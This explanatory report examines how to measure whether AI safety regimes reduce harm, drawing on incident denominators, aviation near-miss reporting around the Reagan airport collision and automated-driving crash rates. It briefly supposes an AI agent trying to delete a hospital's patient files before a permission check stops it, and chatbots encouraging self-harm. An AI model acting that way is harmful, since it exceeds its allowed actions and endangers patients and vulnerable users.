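# Measuring whether AI safety governance works: incident records, near misses and evaluation results

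## What it means for an AI safety regime to be effective

An AI safety regime is a set of rules or voluntary commitments intended to make artificial intelligence safer, together with the bodies that apply and check them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, includes a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places disclosure and reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count. Some companies have also made voluntary safety commitments.

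The effectiveness of a regime is the difference it makes to harm or risk, compared with what would have happened without it. This is hard to establish, because a company can obey every rule in a regime while its products keep hurting people at the same rate as before. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the regime, such as a developer fixing a fault that customers complained about.

### From rule to harm

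When regulation works, it does so through a sequence of causes. Bennear and Coglianese describe this sequence for pollution law in *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (2004). A government adopts and enforces a rule to change what firms do, and if the policy works, that change improves the air, the water or people's health. Susan Dudley, who works on regulatory evaluation at George Washington University, divides the sequence into finer steps, including a change in exposure to a pollutant between changed behaviour and changed health.

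For AI the chain runs from a rule to compliance, then to changed behaviour by companies, changed risk and changed harm. Suppose a government required every company with a public chatbot to publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. An evaluator could measure something at each link:

| Link | A possible measure |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | Share of chatbot users whose provider falls under the rule |
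| Compliance | Share of those providers that have published a protocol |
| Behaviour | Share of providers that retrained a model or delayed a release because of the protocol |
| Risk | Share of test conversations in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Harm | Cases of self-harm to which a chatbot contributed, per million conversations on the subject |

The measures of rules, compliance and behaviour are process indicators, which track what a regulator or a company does, while the measures of risk and harm are outcome indicators.

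The chain from compliance to reduced harm can break at any point. A provider might comply fully by publishing a protocol that describes what its chatbot already did, without changing the chatbot's behaviour. Another might retrain its model in good faith but add a safeguard that fails in long conversations. Even if the safeguard works, users who dislike it may move to a chatbot that the rule does not cover. Dudley lists substitution among the behavioural changes in her model, and it can leave total harm unchanged even though every covered product has become safer. In an example from Bennear and Coglianese, a new initiative may increase the number of enforcement actions an agency brings, but that number measures the agency's output, and an evaluator still has to check whether pollution fell.

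Evaluators nevertheless spend much of their time on the early links, because data on them arrive sooner and cost less. Some substitution is unavoidable. Bennear and Coglianese accept emissions or concentrations in the air as a proxy when nobody can measure the health effects of a toxic chemical directly. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it tracks the harm, and in the chatbot case that connection looks weak. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the people in several reported suicides had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. A test that uses single prompts could show steady improvement and still miss the danger in conversations that long.

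How legislators write a rule partly determines whether anyone can trace its effect on harm. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades a policy's measurability on two five-step scales, one for whether it defines quantifiable objectives and one for whether it provides for collecting and reporting the relevant data. A law could earn the top grade on both scales and have no effect on harm, because the scales cover only whether people could find out if it worked.

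### The comparison nobody can observe

The effectiveness of a regime is the difference between the harm that occurs with it in place and the harm that would have occurred over the same period without it. Only one of these ever happens, so the difference cannot be observed directly. Bennear and Coglianese define a programme's effect as the change in outcomes "that would not have occurred but for the program". They describe an experiment that would measure it, in which a researcher imposes a regulation on a county, records the pollution, travels back in time to replay history without the regulation, and subtracts one result from the other.

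A regime's effect depends on what would have happened without it, which before-and-after figures don't show. Suppose, hypothetically, that harm from an AI product falls from 50 cases per million uses to 25 after a regime begins. If commercial pressure on developers would have brought the rate down to 30 anyway, the regime prevented 5 cases per million, a fifth of the fall. If more capable models would have pushed the rate up to 80, the regime prevented 55 cases per million. If the rate would have dropped to 20 without the regime, the regime added 5 cases per million.

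Pollution can fall under a stricter rule mostly for other reasons, as sulphur dioxide did under the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency designated some counties as "non-attainment" areas for sulphur dioxide and regulated them more strictly, and sulphur dioxide then fell faster there than elsewhere. The economist Michael Greenstone, whose study Bennear and Coglianese recount, used nearly twenty years of data and accounted for county income, employment and population, among other things. He attributed only a small part of the fall to non-attainment status, and that part was generally not statistically significant.

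Voluntary programmes are also hard to evaluate because firms choose whether to join. Managers who care about the environment are more likely to enrol their firm in an environmental programme, and their firm would probably have polluted less anyway. Comparing AI companies that signed a safety commitment with those that did not raises the same problem, since a company's prior attitude to safety affects both whether it signs and its safety record. Researchers can use statistical methods to approximate what would have happened without the programme, but these methods are less reliable when the outcomes are rare.

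In practice, evaluators compare results with a baseline level of harm or performance, such as last year's injury rate, the rate in a place without the rule, or the rate at which human drivers crash per mile. Each baseline is an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which was not observed, and the quality of any claim about effectiveness depends on how good that estimate is.

### Incidents, near misses and exposure

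An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. Laws and databases define the term differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts potential dangers alongside harms in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha and colleagues object that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. They describe the California and New York laws as narrower still, because these cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Two records can therefore differ in size because their definitions differ.

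A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, tries to delete a hospital's patient files and a permission check stops it, that is a near miss. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a narrower definition: failures that a person or a system catches before execution. This definition excludes a deletion that went through but caused no harm because a backup happened to exist.

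Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or agent runs, and is the denominator of a rate. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template: among a given group that meets a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period? In their worked example, the exposure consists of conversations in which US users seek support from an AI system about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is a conversation in which the system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Ten million new users who only want recipes would not increase this exposure.

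The recording rate is the share of events that people both detect and enter in a record.

### What a count of incidents is made of

Raw counts from any source, Mengesha and colleagues point out, mix together at least the propensity of people to observe and report incidents, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. If each event produces at most one record, the relation is a simple product:

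recorded events = exposure × true harm rate × recording rate

The number of recorded harms can double even as the harm rate halves, if use of a product grows fast enough. Suppose a product is used 1 million times in its first year and harms 50 people, and one harm in five is recorded, giving 10 records. In the second year, the developer improves the product so that it harms 25 people per million uses, but it is used 4 million times. It therefore harms 100 people, and at the same recording rate there are 20 records.

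The total number of people harmed has also doubled, so the rising count reflects a real increase in harm. A health service planning for the injured needs that total, but judging whether each use of the product has become safer requires the rate. Inferring the rate's direction from the count would suggest that each use has become more dangerous, when it has become safer.

Michael Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported AI harms double in a year, he writes, systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, detection may be better, or deployment may have doubled. These call for very different policy responses, but without a denominator we cannot tell them apart from the data. In the product above, the recording rate includes both detection and reporting. If people detect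 40 per cent of harms and enter half of what they detect, the recording rate is 20 per cent. The table starts from the first-year figures and shows how each of Santoro's explanations, and then the change in the worked example, produces the same 20 records.

| What changed | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share detected | Share of detected harms entered | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
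| Nothing (first year) | 1 million | 50 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Systems fail more often | 1 million | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Reporting improves | 1 million | 50 | 40% | 100% | 20 |
| Detection improves | 1 million | 50 | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| Deployment doubles | 2 million | 50 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Deployment quadruples, harm rate halves | 4 million | 25 | 40% | 50% | 20 |

Santoro thinks automated driving largely avoids the problem, because regulators can observe miles driven as well as crashes. In other areas, the denominator is missing or disputed. For deepfakes, it could be the number of synthetic files made, the number of people who see them, or the number of settings in which one could cause harm, and no registry records any of these. In hiring, an estimated 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences.

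Health care shows that the denominator of an incident rate is a choice even where data are plentiful. Santoro considers three options: all outputs of a model, all documented decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or all patient encounters in which an AI system is active. If 10 adverse outcomes occurred across 5,000 hospital stays, in which AI systems produced 1 million outputs and informed 20,000 decisions, the rate could correctly be reported as 10 per million outputs, 500 per million decisions or 2,000 per million stays. A hospital that switched from counting stays to counting outputs would report a rate 200 times lower for the same number of adverse outcomes.

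The incident record gives only the product of several unknowns, so an analyst needs outside evidence to estimate them separately. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses proxies for exposure, adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google Trends data to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. Mengesha and colleagues rank their estimates by the strength of the evidence, with direct measurement first, then combined proxies, then expert judgement. They give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred or the experts cannot agree.

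Trends in harm are easier to estimate than levels. If the recording rate stays the same between two years, it cancels out when an analyst divides one year's count by the other's, and the analyst then needs only exposure data to tell whether the harm rate is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues build on this by sorting problems according to whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. The invented product would fall in their "mitigating" category, where exposure grows and the harm rate falls, which they say suggests that existing safeguards are working. But the rate could also fall for another reason. Early users of a product may be unusually vulnerable, in which case the rate will fall as ordinary users arrive, whatever the safeguards do.

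The assumption of a constant recording rate is also least reliable just when a new regime begins. Many AI regimes consist largely of reporting duties, and an effective reporting duty raises the recording rate. Suppose the invented product improves exactly as before, but a new law raises the recording rate from 20 to 60 per cent. The number of records then rises from 10 in the first year to 60 in the second, even though the harm rate has halved and the law has worked as intended.

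Some harms are also more likely than others to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its method favours acute, legally visible events. Dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and seldom produce a single reportable event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, finds that public attention inflates media-based incident counts, while declining coverage lowers them as AI becomes routine. The paper says under-reporting probably dominates, but it has not measured this. It also notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a careful company can look worse than a negligent one.

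The amount of harm that each incident entry represents can also change from year to year. For their self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mainly from news reports, and found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries each described one person's suicide. The 2025 entries included three composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, and the estimated harms behind all 12 entries came to between 10,014 and 110,025. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold while the estimated number of harms rose at least five thousandfold, and most of the increase in harms must reflect a new kind of source.

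### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about AI safety regimes comes mainly from incident records, compliance checks and evaluations, each of which covers a different step between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent.

Incident records are the measure closest to actual harm, but besides the problem with denominators, they tend to miss the cases where safeguards work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, acknowledges that its counts depend on who publishes and that people seldom report controls that work. A safeguard that stops 999 of 1,000 attacks may appear in such a record only once, as a failure. Near-miss reports, if someone collects them, could supply some of the missing successes.

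Compliance checks establish whether a company did what a rule demands, which outsiders often cannot tell. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compared 480 incidents with the requirements of several governance frameworks. It separated "insufficient evidence" from non-compliance, because missing public documents can mean either that a company neglected its duty or that it did the work and published nothing. Even confirmed compliance is weak evidence about the later links in the chain. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data gathered for monitoring or compliance can be accurate and still fail to support a claim about how safe a system is. The logged event may be a poor measure of safety, the exposure may be undefined, the conditions of use may differ from those in the claim, or the company's choices about what to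 log may have shaped the result. This last problem has no clean solution, because a system's operator usually holds the best data on its use and also has an interest in the answer. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for open methods and independent replication where feasible, but they do not dismiss operators' figures outright.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. The tester knows exactly how many trials were run, so can calculate a failure rate, and can do this before anyone is hurt. However, the result may not hold outside the test conditions. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2 per cent of test conversations, the rate among real users could be higher or lower, depending on how their conversations differ from those in the test.

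### Acting before the evidence exists

Policymakers seldom have good evidence from any of these sources when they must decide. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI changes so quickly that responding early may entrench policies that do not work, while responding late may leave society open to serious risks. The same worry appears in an earlier California State Assembly analysis, which describes sceptics' view that the evidence is still too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The analysis counters this view with a warning from the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

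Part of the disagreement is about what should count as evidence. If only observed harm counts, a government has to wait for harm before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises researchers and policymakers who want to avoid highly committal policy until there is compelling evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence, and recommends policies designed to generate more.

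Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as such a policy. The law relies on frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. This eases the dilemma for legislators writing the next law, because they will know more about the risks. It helps less with judging SB 53 itself. Evidence of how dangerous AI systems are doesn't show how much a law has reduced the danger, which requires a baseline from before the law took effect. A reporting system that opens on the day the duty to report begins has no earlier reports for comparison. If reports then increase each year, the cause could be a rising harm rate, growing use of AI, or companies learning to report.

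## Aviation: what near-miss reporting can and cannot show

Proposals for reporting AI incidents often take the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. Since April 1976, it has collected accounts of near misses and hazards from people who work in aviation, so that others can learn from them. The reports cannot show how often near misses happen, and nobody knows how many lives the system has saved, even though fifty years of reports should make ASRS easier to judge than an AI law with no history.

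### How the system works

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators then found another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

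The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding a reporting system and asking NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that people would be reluctant to report to an agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Anyone may file a report. The system received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, other civilian pilots 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent a few hundred each. The system received an average of about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million.

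People who file reports get limited protection from penalties. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the FAA's policy, which says the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule but will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known about it. The policy excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence, so the protection mostly covers events that stopped short of an accident.

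Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who may phone the reporter to clarify details. They combine reports about the same event into one record, remove anything that identifies the reporter, and destroy the original. Only some reports get the full analysis that leads to an entry in the public database. Linda Connell, who directed the system at the time, told the news outlet InvestigateWest that the share was 20 per cent.

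NASA has no authority to fix hazards itself, so when a report describes one that needs fixing, the analysts send an alert to an organisation that does. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge an X painted on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake that pavement for part of the taxiing area. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

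### Why the reports do not give a rate

The FAA warns users of the ASRS database that nobody investigates the reports, except through the alert process, and that many similar events go unreported. It says the information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", though it may be very effective for identifying hazards.

A fall in reports does not necessarily mean that flying has become safer. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Charter operators in a separate, smaller scheme filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists milder weather, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons, but could not determine how much each contributed.

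Between April 2001 and December 2004, NASA surveyed more than 29,000 pilots to measure the rate of safety incidents, asking how many hours and flights they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. The National Research Council later concluded that flaws in the survey's design made the data unfit for measuring rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). Valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which chance determines who takes part (National Research Council, 2009, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service*), whereas ASRS reporters select themselves.

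### The claim that reporting cut aviation deaths

Convergence Analysis (2024), an AI governance research group, repeats the claim that ASRS sharply cut the rate of deaths in US aviation when it was introduced, but offers no supporting comparison. Such a comparison would be hard to make because ASRS opened to the whole country at once, leaving no group of US pilots without it.

Much else changed over the same period. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry ground proximity warning systems, which warn crews when they are about to fly into terrain. Engines became more reliable and simulators more realistic. Deaths would probably have fallen even without ASRS, and an evaluator would need to know by how much.

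Some of the other improvements also came partly from ASRS. NASA says the system was key to the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other's mistakes, and that it contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against distractions during critical phases of flight. NASA also traces collision-avoidance equipment partly to ASRS. If analysts adjusted for these changes, they would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure, but if they didn't, they would also credit ASRS with other people's work on them.

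Other countries started similar schemes later, including the United Kingdom in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. An evaluator could look for a drop in deaths after each start date, but I would not expect a clear answer.

Those countries fly many of the same aircraft and could read NASA's published lessons before their own schemes opened. Fatal crashes are also rare in any one country. NASA calls the accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable". The evidence is better for individual hazards, such as the painted X in Los Angeles, where a report led to an alert, which led to a repair.

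### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River, and the jet was about to land on runway 33. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane on that approach. Controllers routinely relied on helicopter pilots to see other aircraft and keep clear of them.

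The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found several records of close encounters from before the midair collision near Reagan National Airport (DCA). Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, presented the analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Period | Monthly average |
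| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports by airline pilots | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 1.5 (85 in total) |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 |
| Automated FAA risk-detection system | Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
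| Radar-based FAA data | Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 |

The pilots' reports came through airline programmes separate from ASRS, though ASRS also held relevant reports. If each of the 85 reports described a different encounter, pilots reported about 0.4 per cent as many events as the automated system detected, but 27 per cent as many as the radar data placed within 500 feet. These figures are not true recording rates because the periods and areas differ. In many of the wider encounters, pilots also had nothing to report because they were keeping their distance by sight, as the procedures allowed. They may not have noticed others.

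Unlike ASRS, the automated data include the total number of operations, so a rate can be calculated. Michigan Public (2025) reports 15,214 close-proximity events across 944,179 commercial operations, or about 16 per 1,000. In 85 of those events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The number of pilot reports is also 85, but this is a coincidence. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy told reporters in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final analysis attributes the matching monthly average to the automated system.

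People at the airport had understood the danger for years. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. The FAA did neither. It also rejected the group's proposal to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to movements on the ground.

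The automated system also generated 874 risk reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near mid-air collision. They focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally check for voluntary reports about the same events. PSA Airlines had no access to the FAA's proximity data, and helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that "the data was there" but "wasn't effectively analyzed to see we had this risk."

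The encounter count was harder to interpret at the time than it seems in hindsight. An average of 390 encounters a month is alarming only if other busy airports have fewer, and airports were hard to compare because the FAA had no standard measure of when aircraft were too close. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define such a measure and publish a database of encounters. The failure to act on the controllers' warnings is harder to excuse, because the controllers had identified a particular stretch of route and proposed a remedy.

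### Whether near misses and accidents move together

Safety engineers often draw accidents as a triangle, with many near misses at the base and a few deaths at the tip. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People use the triangle to support two separate claims: that near misses and accidents have the same causes, and that their numbers rise and fall together.

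The evidence that near misses and accidents share causes is fairly good when the events closely resemble each other. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 had made the same mistake as the TWA crew. At Reagan, the 2013 near miss happened in the same area as the 2025 collision, and a 2015 report to ASRS described a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33. However, investigators start from a crash and look backwards, so they are bound to notice the near misses that resemble it. The radar data also showed clusters of encounters north and south of the airport, away from the collision site.

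There is less reason to expect the numbers of near misses and collisions to move together. The risk in a near miss depends on the remaining protection, which at Reagan varied with altitude. The jet's collision-avoidance system could not issue climb or descend instructions below 900 feet during descent, because designers had suppressed them at low altitude to limit nuisance alerts. Two aircraft passing 300 feet apart over the river therefore had less protection than two passing 300 feet apart at cruising height. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could issue these instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 per cent. Such a system could prevent collisions while leaving the number of encounters at greater distances almost unchanged.

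The count can also fall without any gain in safety. Homendy's testimony cites a 2007 study of 607 conflict alerts, which warn controllers when aircraft seem likely to come too close. Controllers did not respond to 44 per cent of the alerts at facilities handling traffic around airports, and no operational errors followed in those cases. The testimony puts the share of nuisance alerts at 81 to 87 per cent. If an engineer removed half of the nuisance alerts, a regulator that counted alerts as near misses would record a large improvement, even though the aircraft flew as before.

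Even accidents and deaths can move in opposite directions. BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* (2026) reports that airliner accidents fell from 140 in 2024 to 101 in 2025, while deaths rose from 268 to more than 400. A single year is weak evidence, since one crash of a full airliner can determine the total. A regulator can still use near misses to find hazards, and their larger numbers add some statistical power. But it would need separate evidence that a fall in near misses meant fewer deaths.

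### What AI schemes could copy

An AI scheme could copy most of how ASRS is organised: an independent body to receive reports, a waiver with a deadline and clear exclusions, and expert analysts who send warnings to whoever can act on them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose passing on near misses that reveal a fault affecting other systems, whereas the EU and California laws mostly require reporting only after harm has occurred. After the collision near Reagan airport, it would also be sensible to require anyone who receives a warning to answer it, with reasons if they decline to act. The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 recalled getting little explanation from senior management.

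Protecting people from punishment is not enough to make them report. NTSB investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in the Army units involved, yet the brigade's pilots had filed no operational hazard reports in the year before the collision. Research cited by the NTSB suggests pilots also stay silent because reporting takes effort and they doubt it will change anything.

The waiver of penalties is harder to transfer to AI. Pilots hold certificates that the FAA can suspend, so a promise not to suspend them matters to pilots. AI engineers need no licence and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent. Confidentiality is also harder to protect because only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a failure may reveal which company it came from. Until 1995, ASRS records omitted even the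 make and model of the aircraft. Removing the equivalent details from an AI report could make it useless to other developers.

Shared equipment makes it easier to apply one aviation crew's lessons to others. A warning about a confusing chart is useful to every crew that flies with that chart. A fault in a widely used AI model likewise concerns all of that model's customers, but a competitor with a different model and safeguards may not be able to apply the fix.

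The largest difference between aviation and AI is in the logs. Radar and transponders recorded the encounters at Reagan whether or not anyone filed a report, so investigators could see how much the voluntary reports had missed. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in health care had also missed incidents. They recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports for AI and exploring automated data collection. AI developers could log every agent run and every action that a permission check blocked, but the companies would own the logs. AI also has no measure like feet of separation between aircraft for judging how close a blocked action came to causing harm.

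## Automated driving: crash reports with miles and a human baseline

Automated driving has better data on harm than any other use of AI. US companies must report crashes to a federal regulator, one large operator publishes the miles its cars have driven, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. An evaluator can therefore calculate a harm rate and compare it with a human baseline. Aviation's voluntary reports never made this possible. The mileage data is the weak point because companies can choose not to publish it.

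### The reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The Order binds only the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, currently 106. It covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, controls steering and speed but needs a human driver to pay attention throughout.

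A company must report a crash that had one of the results below if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The deadlines come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
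| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a news story or a lawsuit and has not verified the claim. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

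The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires less reporting than its predecessors. It abolished one-day reports, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash when none has anything to add. It also dropped Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away, which NHTSA (2021) had included. Consumer Reports, a consumer research and advocacy organisation, welcomed the programme's survival but complained that the new version did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies. The amendment also created a break in the data, because some minor crashes would disappear from the totals even if the cars drove exactly as before.

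The Order runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, keeps it unchanged for now and announces plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. NHTSA declined commenters' requests to add fleet mileage, reports of near misses and independent verification. It describes the Order as an early warning of defects, says it can request mileage during an investigation, and argues that the additions would burden companies. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since one detailed report can be enough to open an investigation. But the public cannot calculate a crash rate for any company that keeps its mileage private.

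A separate rule that NHTSA is planning might eventually help. According to the federal regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, it would define driving skills that automated vehicles must demonstrate in tests, along with metrics for tracking safety outcomes.

### What the regulator warns about

NHTSA's crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that the reports do not necessarily represent all crashes. Automated vehicles carry many sensors and usually send detailed data to their operators. Many Level 2 cars record much less, and private individuals own most of them, so a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains. A manufacturer with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars crash just as often, because it has a higher recording rate in the recorded-events identity.

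The reports also contain errors and gaps. Companies must file before they have verified the facts, and in earlier versions they sometimes confused automated driving with Level 2 assistance. They may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the narrative of what happened. Some crashes appear several times, because companies file updates or more than one company reports the same event. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed redundant records from the automated-driving data for 2021 to 2024 and reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Counting every record would have overstated the number of incidents by 73 per cent. General Motors had filed duplicates of the reports from its subsidiary Cruise, and a contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers had duplicated some of Waymo's.

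The largest gap is in exposure data. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Santoro says mandatory reporting, including NHTSA's, makes both crashes and miles observable, but NHTSA's notice contradicts his claim about miles.

Crash counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 automated-driving incidents in the NHTSA data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, a rise of 90 per cent. Over the same period, Waymo's annual driverless mileage roughly tripled, from about 39 million miles to about 120 million. This only weakly suggests that crashes per mile fell, because the counts cover every company and the reporting threshold changed in mid-2025. Mengesha and colleagues also found that Waymo accounted for 68 per cent of the crash reports but only about 49 per cent of the miles in an industry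 association's total. Waymo's cars might crash more often than its competitors', or Waymo might report more fully or drive on busier streets.

Dividing incident counts by mileage from a separate source does not necessarily make them comparable with human crash rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divided incidents from the AI Incident Database by automated miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles, close to the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper cautions that its incidents include near misses and software anomalies, and that some happened outside California. Because the two rates count different things, their closeness is little evidence that automated vehicles crash about as often as human drivers.

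### Building a comparable crash rate

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes enough for outsiders to follow how it compares its crash rates with human benchmarks. Its public data page uses the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Kusano and colleagues, Waymo's own researchers. The page now covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. It excludes miles with a supervising driver and any crashes on those miles.

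The next step is to choose an outcome that both sides record similarly. Counting all crashes would be unfair to Waymo, which reports scrapes that a person would ignore. In 41 per cent of the collisions it reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore compares crashes in which someone was injured, an airbag deployed, or someone was seriously injured or killed. It includes crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was legally parked, because police data would not count the vehicle in those cases either.

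For the human baseline, the researchers divide police-reported crashes by the miles people drove. They restrict both figures to passenger vehicles, the cities where Waymo operates and the types of road it uses, leaving out freeways. They also give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city.

NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 therefore gives an estimate of the true rate. Waymo applies this correction to crashes with any injury, but not to airbag or serious-injury crashes.

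The table shows the results for crashes with any injury. The last column multiplies Waymo's miles in each city by the human rate there.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | Crashes expected at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 180 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 553 |
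| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 167 |
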